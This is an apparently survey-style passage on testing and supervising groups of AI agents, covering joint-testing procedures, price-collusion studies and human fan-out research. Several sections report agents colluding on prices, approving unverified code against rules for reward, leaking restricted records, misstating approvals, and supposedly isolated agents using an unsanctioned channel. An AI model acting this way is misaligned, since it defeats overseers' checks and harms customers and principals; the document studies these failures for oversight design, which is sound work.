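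For language-model agents, having the code means being able to run a copy with the same memory, prompt and messages. If the agent picks its words at random, one copy shows only one possible future, so the supervisor has to run many copies and count how often each outcome occurs. The copies also need messages from the other agents, so the supervisor has to copy the whole group.

This advantage lasts only while the agents can't observe the forecast or anything done in response to it. In the proof, a player's prediction fails because the player has to act on it where the opponent can see. A supervisor who publishes forecasts, or intervenes whenever a forecast looks bad, also gives the agents something to learn from. If they learn to anticipate the interventions, the supervisor has become another player, and a copy of the group without the supervisor will no longer predict what the group does.

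## Testing the agents together rather than one at a time

A supervisor who can copy the whole group can also test it before release. In the standard engineering approach, as Richard and colleagues describe it, testers check each component, then assemble the system and check only what the new connections add. That works when a written specification fixes the connections in advance. The connection between language-model agents consists of the text one agent writes and how another interprets it, so an agent in a group receives inputs that testers didn't give it when they tested it alone.

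### Permitted actions that break a shared rule

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) measured how often groups of language-model agents fail in simulated companies. In one company, five customer-service agents can each pay a customer compensation up to their own limit, and the company also caps the customer's total. If the cap is $40 and each agent can pay $15, three $15 payments exceed the cap even though each is allowed. Across ten language models, the agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, although they could look up what the customer had already received. Under stronger pressure to perform, they checked those payments less often and paid more.

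The other four tasks involved review, handoffs, delegation and routing.

| Task | Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Compensate a customer within a shared cap | The total exceeded the cap | 78.3% |
| Find the cause of an incident after a vice-president with power over the reviewer blamed a supplier | The reviewer wrongly blamed the supplier too | 20.0% |
| Tell a customer the status of a discount | The email misstated whether anyone had approved it or submitted it for approval | 25.3% |
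| Answer a question with help from a specialist agent that can read restricted records | Restricted information reached someone with no right to it | 77.8% |
| Send a contract to a suitable reviewer | It went to a reviewer without the necessary policy evidence | 62.1% |

When an intern rather than the vice-president blamed the supplier, the reviewer agreed in only 1.7% of runs. In the discount task, errors could come to seem more authoritative as agents passed them on. In one run, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. A summary didn't mention that approval was missing, the sales record listed the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer presented the discount as approved.

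Ma and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke such failures, so the rates don't estimate how often they happen in real companies. But the results suggest that a supervisor can't avoid the problem by choosing the best-behaved model. No model was safest at all five tasks, and a model's rank on one task only weakly predicted its rank on another. Some of that disagreement is noise, since each model had 6 to 24 runs per task, but all the correlations were lower than they would typically be if the tasks shared one underlying ranking.

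The researchers then repaired the workflows, for example by sending the requester's permissions along with the request. In 100 new runs, all with one model, the original failures occurred only three times. But an auditing agent flagged 30 other problems in those runs, so a repaired group needs to be tested again.

### How to run a joint test

The procedure below combines controls from several of the studies in this section.

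1. Run each agent alone on the tasks it will have in the group, for as long as the group will run. Check that it really is alone: Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicating through an unsanctioned channel.
2. Run the agents in pairs, and then as a full group with the tools, memory and prompts they will have after release.
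3. Vary who hears whom. For each pair, this means no messages, messages in one direction, messages in the other, and messages both ways. Deliver the same messages in different orders as well.
4. Repeat every condition with new random seeds, the numbers that determine an agent's random choices. Use the same set of seeds in each condition, so that chance affects all of them as equally as possible.
5. Save a running group and make two copies. In one copy, force a single agent to act differently for one round, then let both copies continue. Record how the others respond, whether they return to their earlier behaviour, and how long that takes.
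6. Do the same without forcing anything, to see how far two copies drift apart by themselves. Also test a group that is known to respond, to confirm that the test can detect a response.

Testers can't run every combination of agents and connections. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups of one or more, and each extra agent roughly doubles the number of groups. Ten agents also have 90 possible one-way channels between them, and if each can be open or closed, there are about 10^27 ways to connect the agents. It makes sense to test the connections planned for release first, then the pairs that exchange the most messages or share the most resources.

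Testing agents together also requires many repeated runs. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes about 200 independent runs in each condition. With fewer runs, testers can easily mistake noise for a group effect. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

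### The effect of listening

Interacting with an exact copy of itself can change an agent's behaviour. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, ran two copies of GPT-2, an early language model, for 200 rounds. Both started from the same topic, the shape of the Earth. There were three conditions: the copies had no contact, one read the other's messages, or each read the other's. Each condition had ten runs with matched seeds.

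A program sorted each round's output into three categories: failed attempts, a category called D, and everything else. At the less random of two settings, a copy running alone produced D in about 4% of rounds, while a copy that read another's messages produced it in about 25%. The sender stayed at about 4%, so the reader wasn't imitating it. When the messages went the other way, the other copy changed instead, and when both copies read each other's messages, both produced far more D.

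Li and colleagues also replaced the live sender with other sources of text. When they gave the listener more of its own earlier text, its D share ended up only 3 percentage points above the sender's, compared with 21 points in the live runs. When they gave it a recording of a third copy that had never been in contact with it, the gap was 22 points. The large gap therefore depended on text from elsewhere, but it made little difference whether that text came from a live agent. Testers can use recordings to study one-way influence without running a live sender, but not to study what happens when the sender reacts to the replies.

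The order of messages can also matter. In one example, the researchers gave GPT-2 five prewritten questions, including whether vaccines are bad. Its answer to that question was yes when it came after four questions about hurting people or the model itself, but no when it came first. The answers to the other questions changed too. A test that always delivers messages in the same order could miss this effect.

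The experiment is weak evidence of how today's agents would behave, because this version of GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters and predates the training that teaches models to follow instructions. The rise in category D doesn't show that the listener got better or worse, since the researchers' code defines D and the share of strictly correct answers hardly changed. The listener also had more chances to produce D, because the sender failed to produce usable text in at least 60% of its rounds and the listener failed far less often. Li and colleagues report that the main difference remains after they exclude failed rounds. Still, testing either copy alone would have predicted the pair's behavior poorly.

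### Human-like averages without human-like adjustment

Joint tests can mislead when testers record only the final result. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 Llama-3.3-70B agents in a game that 764 people had already played. Each player picks one of nine places to forage. Places further out offer more food but a higher risk of a predator attack. The players first practise alone, then each pair forages at the midpoint of its two choices for 60 rounds and shares the outcome.

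The researchers gave the agents cautious, neutral or risk-seeking personalities. On average, the bolder member of a pair became more careful and the more careful one became bolder, just as in human pairs. (The cautious agents moved further than the bold ones, which was the other way round in people.)

Round by round, people and agents behaved quite differently. People moved more when they were further from their partner (coefficient −0.371), and this effect was weaker in agents (−0.076). People also responded when their partner had just moved towards them (−0.147), but the agents' response was too small to distinguish from zero (−0.016). A supervisor who knew only the averages might expect an agent to follow a partner that suddenly changed course, as a person tends to, and would probably be wrong.

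The agents' own accounts of who was responsible for an outcome were almost no help in judging how readily they compromised. After each round, the players divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner. People who gave their partner's outcomes more weight when choosing also had less tendency to claim more credit than blame (a correlation of −0.25). In the agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it practically disappeared once the researchers accounted for the distance between the partners. Okada and colleagues tested one model with assigned personalities, so other agents may well adjust differently, but their recommendation to audit behaviour trial by trial seems sound in any case.

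### Forcing one agent to deviate

If two agents behave alike, each may be responding to the other, or both may be following fixed habits that happen to match. Observation alone often can't show which, but a tester can find out by forcing one agent to change its behavior and checking whether the other responds.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how valuable every action seems in every situation. An action here was one of 15 prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, giving 225 situations. After each round, the algorithm updated one entry:

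new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α controls how fast each algorithm learns, and δ controls how much weight it gives future profits. The algorithms had no instructions to collude and could communicate only through their prices. Yet on average their profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

High prices alone don't establish collusion, because a poor learner might never discover that undercutting is profitable. In 1,000 sessions, Calvano and colleagues therefore waited for prices to settle, forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single round, and then let both carry on. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other algorithm cut its price by about 13% in the next round, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices mostly returned to their old level within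 five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the algorithm that made it. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting and then resume colluding.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute that interpretation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and saw the same pattern, with the forced cut losing money in 92% of pairs. They then forced one algorithm to raise its price instead, and in 960 pairs the other responded with the same kind of price cut. In about nine pairs out of ten, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same resting pattern, so prices in those pairs would have returned after any disturbance, whether or not it was cheating.

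Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a rule that punishes every departure from an agreed price might also react to increases. Two of their other tests are harder to reconcile with deterrence. In one, they paired each algorithm with a scripted rival that kept its price high until someone undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the algorithms undercut this rival. In the other, they calculated the best possible plan against each algorithm's actual partner and found that it would earn an average of 17.5% more than the algorithm was earning.

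Calvano and colleagues had concluded that their trained algorithms could be exploited very little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the kind of deviation each study examined. They read the earlier calculation as covering an algorithm that changes one price and then returns to its old policy, whereas theirs covers a plan that can keep deviating. Training may also explain part of the difference, since the gain was only 10.4% in five pairs trained under the original stopping rule.

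The forced cut showed how the other algorithm would respond to a one-round disturbance, which is often what a supervisor wants to predict. Finding out why the algorithm responded, or whether a cleverer rival could profit, takes more tests, including some with forced changes in a harmless direction, changes that last several rounds, or different partners.

### Do language models punish too?

Early evidence on language models was less direct. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which pairs of GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues inferred that the agents were punishing each other, partly from how each agent's price followed its rival's previous price. They also rewound some runs and added worries about a price war to an agent's notes, and that agent then charged more.

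Garra repeated the basic experiment with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect that depended heavily on the prompt. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs when the instructions stressed protecting profitability, and in 29% when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. Both prompts told the agent to maximise long-run profit, so a test could give the wrong forecast if its prompt were worded slightly differently from the released version's.

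Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that prices can move together even when each seller only maximises its current profit. Such a seller follows 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut because its own best price has fallen. Tran and Yu therefore copied a running market and forced one agent to deviate from its price in one copy, leaving another copy undisturbed. Suppose both agents charge 1.81 and the researchers cut one agent's price by 10%, to 1.63. If the other agent charges 1.63 in the next round of that copy but still 1.81 in the undisturbed one, it has matched the whole cut. Tran and Yu call the response punishment if it exceeds what maximising current profit would explain and the deviation is unprofitable.

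They also compared copies in which they had forced nothing. On their own servers, the two copies' answers agreed in 94% to 98% of calls. Through OpenAI's API, where a seed doesn't guarantee the same answer, they agreed in only 23% to 45%. Testers can learn almost nothing from a single pair of copies there, so they have to average over many.

Of the nine pricing agents that worked from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, matching it almost exactly. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one, which is another reason to compare an agent's explanations with its actions.

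Tran and Yu then trained some copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a scripted rival that repeated the agent's last price, and others against one that kept undercutting. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds of agent could earn close to monopoly profits. Agents trained against the repeating rival ignored a forced price cut. Those trained against the undercutting rival could match the cut in full, but they punished reliably enough to discourage cheating in only four of nine training runs. A supervisor looking only at profits could miss this difference in how the agents respond to price cuts.

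### What joint tests miss

Testing every pair doesn't show how a larger group will behave. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had sellers running on DeepSeek-R1 compete in groups of two to five. Two sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price, three charged 36% more, four charged 11% more, and five charged 3% more. Someone who had tested only two sellers would not have expected three to charge more, and someone extrapolating from two and three would have expected five to charge the most. Larger groups can also cross the threshold beyond which errors stop dying out, so the group needs testing at full size and again whenever it grows.

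Agents that cooperate in testing may have adapted only to each other. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms from separate training runs and didn't let them learn further, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In a study of language models, Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a patient seller with one that cared only about immediate profit reduced the price increase from 22% to 10%, but pairing a large model with a smaller one left it at 21%.

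Replacing a partner doesn't always break up such cooperation. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that checked each other's code. The rules allowed an agent to approve the other's work only after reading a complete log, but the logs never fit in the messages, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject every time. But approving usually earned a reward. Cahyono waited until both agents in a pair were breaking the rule, then replaced one with a fresh copy that had no memory of the rule-breaking.

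While the reward continued, both agents in GPT-6-Luna pairs with one newcomer were approving again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. The newcomer learned from the reward, as any fresh agent would, but its partner had already learned, so the pair needed less time. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, even two fresh agents were always both approving within five episodes.

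Testers can include a few unfamiliar partners, but not all of them. Reid and colleagues note that some agents already deal with unknown agents on the open internet, where no single organisation controls both sides.

**Learning after release.** In Cahyono's experiment, the fresh replacement always began by following the rule. A tester who stopped after one episode would have found no joint violation, although many pairs were breaking the rule together a few episodes later. Even after a notice that rewards had stopped, both agents in the established pairs still approved unverified work in 56% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model. Wiping both agents' memories ended this, so the tester would have needed to examine agents with realistic memories as well as fresh ones.

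Algorithms that keep learning can also undo much of the effect of a new partner. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, when Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners and let them keep learning, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. A short test would have missed the recovery and suggested that changing partners restores competition.

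Richard and colleagues therefore recommend setting conditions for when test evidence expires and making someone responsible for acting on them. For an agent with memory, a test result should probably expire after a certain amount of new experience, even if the software stays the same, and sooner if the agent gets a new partner.

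## Working out how many agents one person can supervise

Test results go out of date as agents learn, so somebody has to keep watching the group after release. How many agents one person can watch depends mainly on how long each works well without attention and how much attention it then needs. Most of the research is about robots, and it starts with the easiest case, agents that don't interact.

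### Agents that don't affect one another

Suppose a coding agent works well by itself for 20 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 5 minutes of the supervisor's attention (its interaction time). It takes up 5 minutes in every 25, so one person can keep five such agents going. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, express this as

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

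Neglect time is based on the assumption that an agent becomes less effective the longer its supervisor ignores it. It ends when the agent's effectiveness drops below an acceptable minimum, so the same agent has a shorter neglect time when the task is harder or the supervisor sets a higher minimum.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a version that is easier to measure:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

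An agent's *activity time* runs from one command until the agent stops making progress or receives another command. If the coding agent keeps working while the supervisor deals with it, its activity time is 25 minutes and both formulas give five. If it sits idle during those 5 minutes, its activity time is 20 minutes and the answer is four. At the extreme, a car makes progress only while someone is steering it, so its fan-out is about 1.

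Olsen and Wood tested their equation by having eight people race to search simulated mazes for prizes. Each person had 18 robots, and they measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once. The three kinds of robot had the same controls but different abilities.

| What the robot does at an obstacle | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
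| Bounces off and tries to get closer | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Plans a route around obstacles nearby | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |

Nobody can directly time a user's thinking, so Olsen and Wood calculated the last column from the other two. If the equation is right, robots with the same controls should need the same effort, and the differences in the column were not statistically significant. When a smaller display forced people to scroll, the effort rose by 25% to 46%. The calculation can therefore help a designer tell whether an improvement came from better robots or a better interface.

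The equation treats interaction time as fixed, but interaction time seems to grow with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the bouncing robots, which changed how many of them a person could keep moving. Between the fastest speed and the slowest, fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44 and effort rose from 2.53 to 3.51. They divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, working out what to do and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots. If looking after five coding agents raises the interaction time from 5 minutes to 6, the fan-out drops from 5 to 4.3.

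A higher fan-out also doesn't by itself mean that the robots get more done. Slowing the simplest robots from speed 6 to speed 3 raised their fan-out from 1.21 to 2.54, but together they covered about as much ground as before, since speed multiplied by fan-out only rose from 7.3 to 7.6. Slowing the bouncing robots from their fastest speed to their slowest nearly tripled their fan-out but reduced the ground they covered by 45%.

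### Agents that wait their turn

A supervisor can keep all five coding agents busy only if they ask for attention one after another at perfect intervals. In practice two will sometimes need help at once, and one of them has to wait. The table shows what happens if the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around averages of 20 and 5 minutes. (It uses the standard queueing model, in which both times follow exponential distributions.)

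| Agents | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for attention | Average number of agents not waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 2.3 minutes | 2.7 |
| 4 | 69% | 4.0 minutes | 3.4 |
| 5 | 80% | 6.2 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 97% | 16 minutes | 4.8 |

With five agents, one is waiting on average, even though the supervisor is idle a fifth of the time. Adding more agents brings the last column closer to five but never above it. The simple formula therefore gives a ceiling on how many agents can be in use at once, and a supervisor who wants short waits should take on fewer.

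A common correction counts waiting as if it were interaction:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

With three agents, this gives 1 + 20/7.3, or 3.7, so three are manageable. With four, it gives 3.2, so four are too many. This is a strict standard, as the supervisor of three agents is idle almost half the time. The standard makes sense for drones that are running out of battery, but a coding agent that waits a few minutes for an answer usually loses only those minutes.

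The order in which the supervisor handles requests also affects how long agents wait. Suppose one agent needs 10 minutes of help and another needs 2. If the supervisor helps the first agent first, the second waits 10 minutes, but in the opposite order the first waits only 2. Sycara and Lewis's *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* describes experiments in which people supervised simulated rescue robots. People did better when the robots reported that they needed help, but they did worse with a display that showed only the oldest request than with one that showed them all.

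In a second experiment, the robots had four kinds of fault that took different times to fix. Showing the quickest repair first got robots going again about as well as showing the whole list, and people missed fewer victims. It also had advantages over showing the oldest request first, though some of these fell just short of statistical significance. The rule could backfire with adaptive agents, which might learn to describe their problems as small to get help sooner.

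Sycara and Lewis also point out that in real teams, performance per robot falls smoothly as the team grows, instead of collapsing once the team exceeds the fan-out. The queueing model gives a similar result, with the average agent in use 92% of the time in a group of three, 80% in a group of five and 61% in a group of eight.

### Agents that must stay in step

All these calculations assume that dealing with one agent makes no work with another. Sycara and Lewis classify tasks by how the supervisor's effort grows with the number of agents, n, using computer scientists' notation for the running time of programs:

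- **Constant effort, O(1).** The supervisor marks an area on a map, and the robots divide the search among themselves. This takes the same effort for ten robots as for a hundred.
- **Effort proportional to the number of agents, O(n).** The supervisor sets each robot's route or checks each robot's possible sightings of victims. Fan-out formulas apply here, and a second supervisor can take half the robots.
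- **Effort that grows faster than the number of agents, O(>n).** When two robots push a box, moving one corner turns the box, so the supervisor has to move the other robot to straighten it, and then the first robot needs attention again.

Effort in the last class can grow quickly. Suppose that each coding agent still needs 5 minutes in every 25, and that each *pair* of agents needs one more minute to resolve conflicts. Three agents then take 15 + 3 = 18 minutes. Four take 20 + 6 = 26, which is more than the 25 available, and ten would take 50 + 45 = 95.

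Researchers have measured this kind of coordination by its *coordination demand*, the share of an agent's neglect time that the supervisor must spend on other agents to keep them in step with it. In one experiment, 14 people used two simulated robots to push a box along a hallway, with a simple matching task to do in spare moments.

When people steered the robots directly, the coordination demand was 1. They had to switch constantly between the robots, and none of the 14 people completed any of the matching task. When they could give each robot a point to drive to, both robots could move at once and the demand fell below 1. It rose when the researchers replaced one robot with a less capable model, because the uneven pushing needed more correction. The increase was statistically significant for the robot that stayed the same and marginally significant for its new partner.

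Coordination reduces the number of agents one person can supervise in the earlier example. Suppose two coding agents work on closely connected parts of a program, and the supervisor spends half of the first one's neglect time keeping the second in step with it. The first agent takes 5 minutes and its partner 10, so the pair uses 15 of every 25 minutes. The remaining 10 are enough for two independent agents but not for a second pair like the first, although the same supervisor could manage two pairs of independent agents with time to spare. Counting only the free part of the neglect time, the formula gives 1 + 10/5 = 3 instead of 5. The 3 doesn't include the partner, whose time has already been deducted.

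Letting the agents handle some of the coordination reduces the demand. In a second experiment, 19 people searched a simulated building with robots that made maps and robots that carried cameras. When each mapping robot automatically followed a camera robot, the coordination demand for the camera robots fell sharply, and people spent less time controlling the team. They also found slightly more victims, though the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. Across the whole experiment, the researchers did not find the expected link between coordination demand and the number of victims found. Choosing where to search, which coordination demand doesn't measure, seems to have mattered more.

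Constant-effort commands work for a group of any size, but they give the supervisor less influence over what the group does. Sycara and Lewis note that the designers of a swarm fix much of its behaviour in advance, so an operator can't easily change it. In their experiment with 32 people, operators helped a simulated swarm by selecting groups of robots and switching how they moved. With this help, the swarm did worse than a program written specially for the task in open terrain, but better where there were many obstacles.

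If the agents are adaptive, a constant-effort command also leaves them to coordinate among themselves, which can produce the feedback loops, cycles and surprises described in earlier sections. The supervisor therefore has less coordinating to do but more behavior to predict.

### What the supervisor expects of an agent

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it ran unattended. The results were consistently too high for predicting how many robots people could handle. People redirected robots they saw heading for a dead end, and often gave a robot shorter trips than it could manage because they didn't trust it with longer ones.

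*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) models this problem by splitting neglect time into how long a robot can operate by itself and how long the supervisor *thinks* it can. The robot's actual ability sets an upper limit on fan-out. The paper reports that the number of robots people manage falls further below this limit as the gap between the robot's ability and the supervisor's expectation grows. In the paper's experiment, the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out.

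A follow-up study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), again found the new model more accurate than two earlier ones, this time in a different test environment. Perkins (2025) adds in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that the older models cover only one-to-one interaction, not commands to a whole group.

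Simple arithmetic (not Perkins and colleagues' formula) shows why a supervisor's expectations matter. Suppose coding agents can work alone for 20 minutes. A nervous supervisor who spends 5 minutes checking each agent after every 10 minutes of work can handle only three. An overconfident supervisor who takes on five and returns to each after 30 minutes will find that it has been stuck or going wrong for the last 10. On average, only 3.6 of the five agents are then doing anything useful, and any mistakes made in those 10 minutes will take extra time to repair.

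**How many agents one person can supervise also depends on how predictable the agents are.** Suppose a second kind of agent also works well for 20 minutes on average, but half the time it goes wrong after 10 minutes and half the time after 30. A supervisor who can't tell which will happen, and must not miss the failure, has to return after 10 minutes. The fan-out is then three instead of five, even though the average is the same. Better forecasts of when the agents will fail, based for example on a good estimate of their reasoning depth, let the same person supervise more of them.

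Forecasting matters less if an agent reliably asks for help when it needs it, but the agent has to recognise its own failures and must not ask too often. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, criticise the standard fan-out measure for assuming ideal conditions. If each coding agent raises one false alarm per cycle, and each alarm takes 2 minutes to dismiss, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3.9.

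Agents that adapt to one another are harder to supervise, because each new agent can shorten the neglect time of all the others. Suppose that in any minute, each agent has a 0.25% chance of doing something that changes another given agent's best behaviour. In a group of five, a supervisor can be 90% sure that an agent's best behaviour will stay the same for about 10 minutes. In a group of ten, this falls to less than 5 minutes.

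If the agents can't adjust to such changes by themselves, and the supervisor wants to be 90% sure, the formula gives a fan-out of about 3 for the group of five and 2 for the group of ten. So enlarging the group reduces the number of agents one person can supervise properly. The fan-out formulas don't account for this because they treat neglect time as a property of a single agent.

### One person and a hundred robots

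In November 2021, two people took turns commanding a swarm of around 100 drones and ground robots at a US Army training site built like a small town. This was the last field exercise of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) recorded the commanders' workload and conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of this size.

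The commanders wore virtual-reality headsets and rarely steered individual robots. They loaded a mission plan that the team had prepared, released it in stages and gave further orders, such as to search the outside of a building. Software usually chose which robots would carry out an order, and each robot planned its own route. Most of the work was therefore close to the constant-effort class. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and looked after the network.

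A program estimated each commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. It counted 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates over 12 shifts, 377 were in this range, or 3.1%. (Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal readings.)

The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network kept failing that day, and the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles through a system that wasn't responding properly. About half an hour later, the same commander was directing over 100 simulated vehicles, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range.

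Pressure from an audience also raised the workload. On the day distinguished visitors came, 16% of the readings were in the overload range while they watched, and about 5% after most of them had left. Launching many vehicles at once usually leaves some of them blocking each other's way, and commanders normally give them time to sort this out. With visitors watching, the commander started giving orders to clear the blockages earlier than usual. (When it's better to leave a swarm alone is part of the next section.)

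One commander described feeling "red lined" when they couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles. In one shift, the software was assigning orders to both real and simulated drones while people were working among the real ones. The commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, and a mistake could have been dangerous. In effect, losing trust in the software meant that the effort the task required grew with the number of drones instead of staying constant.

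The study shows that the job is possible for experts with a good plan and a support team. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years, so a new operator might do much worse. The workload figures are also less certain than they look. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the program estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task, even though one commander considered visual workload the largest part of the job. Stress also seems to have raised the estimates of physical workload.

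The number of robots can also change during a mission, as some fail and others join. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone disappeared, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

People's ratings depended partly on the previous clip. They tended to find a given number of drones harder to watch if the previous clip had shown slightly more drones than if it had shown the same number. If it had shown slightly fewer, they found the drones no harder to watch, or a little easier. This pattern disappeared when the number changed by eight or more. Small changes hardly affected accuracy, but it fell when the number rose by eight and improved when the number dropped by eight.

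Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots a few at a time and removing them in larger batches. Their results were modest, and watching a short clip is much simpler than supervising a mission, so this advice needs testing with people who also have to give orders.

### Several coding agents at once

Programmers now face the same problem with software agents. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, who mostly started extra coding sessions to fill the time while waiting for the first one. The most sessions each developer had run at once ranged from three to eight, and one also described giving small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

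The developers put much of their effort into keeping coordination demand low. Eleven of the 14 divided the code or the tasks so that the agents' work wouldn't overlap, and two more gave each agent a separate project. The last accepted the overlaps and resolved the conflicts afterwards. One developer had found that when agents worked on overlapping parts of the same code, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have, so running the agents in parallel took more attention than it saved.

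The developers also had trouble with queues. Agents often stopped to ask a question that nobody noticed, sometimes because the developer was absorbed in another session. A coding agent's wait for attention therefore includes the time the developer takes to notice that it is waiting.

Long and colleagues tested the ParallelPilot dashboard with 16 developers. It shows when an agent needs attention, records what each agent has done, and warns about tasks that depend on each other or change the same file. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the dashboard, and another 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it.

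| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Effort of keeping track of agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in control. But it would probably have detected one as large as the gain in the same people's awareness of when they were needed, which rose by more than 2.5 points.

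Olsen and Wood's four parts of interaction time suggest an explanation. ParallelPilot helps a person see more quickly which agent needs attention and recall what it was doing, so one person can handle more agents. It does much less to help a developer judge whether an agent has taken the right approach or decide how to correct it, because both require knowing the code.

Some participants said they knew the code less well with the tool. Without it, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing every time they switched sessions, which was tiresome but refreshed their memory. One described "giving up my internal representation", and another was less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. One participant compared the change to an engineer becoming a manager. These remarks come from interviews, and Long and colleagues did not test how well people knew the code. If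 they are right, though, someone with a dashboard might be able to keep more agents running but fix the mistakes of fewer of them.

The study also left out much of what supervisors do, since neither condition required developers to review the code or merge the agents' changes. The gain in completed tasks is therefore weak evidence of how many agents a person can supervise when every result needs checking. Reading one task's output takes 13 minutes, which would by itself limit the fan-out to about 2.5 for agents that work alone for 20 minutes.

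### Which robot findings apply to software agents

Long and colleagues' experiment directly supports the robot finding that a better interface lets the same person handle more agents. Their interviews are also consistent with the research on coordination demand, since developers worked hard to keep their agents' work separate, but Long and colleagues did not measure the demand itself.

The rest applies to software agents only by analogy so far. Long and colleagues didn't measure neglect or interaction times, so their results don't test the fan-out equation. The field exercise and the experiments on repair order, changing swarm size and gaps between ability and expectation all used real or simulated robots.

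The basic arithmetic should also apply to coding agents, because any agents that take turns for one person's attention will form a queue. The neglect times are harder to transfer. Olsen and Wood could count a robot as active while it moved, and their robots stopped when they got stuck. A coding agent on the wrong track may go on producing plausible code, so its neglect time can end without any visible sign. But a supervisor can usually pause a coding agent or undo its changes easily, which isn't true of a drone in the air.

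Developers could test Perkins and colleagues' finding on coding agents with little new equipment. Session logs already record when a developer returns to each agent, and reviewers could later examine the code to find when the agent first went wrong. Comparing the two times would show whether developers return too early or too late, and whether those who best judge when to return can supervise more agents.

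## Deciding when to watch and when to intervene

A supervisor's command changes what the agents that receive it should do, just as another agent's learning does, and often for all of them at once. So a supervisor trying to steady a group also adds change to it. In the group of ten that illustrated the settling test, errors take about 34 steps to halve. If the supervisor gives a new command every 10 steps, about four fifths of the errors caused by the last command remain when the next one arrives.

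### Giving a group time to settle

A swarm can perform better if its supervisor leaves it alone for a while after a command, because its members need time to adjust to one another. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) call this *neglect benevolence* in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Neglect time, by contrast, is based on the assumption that an agent performs worse the longer its supervisor ignores it.

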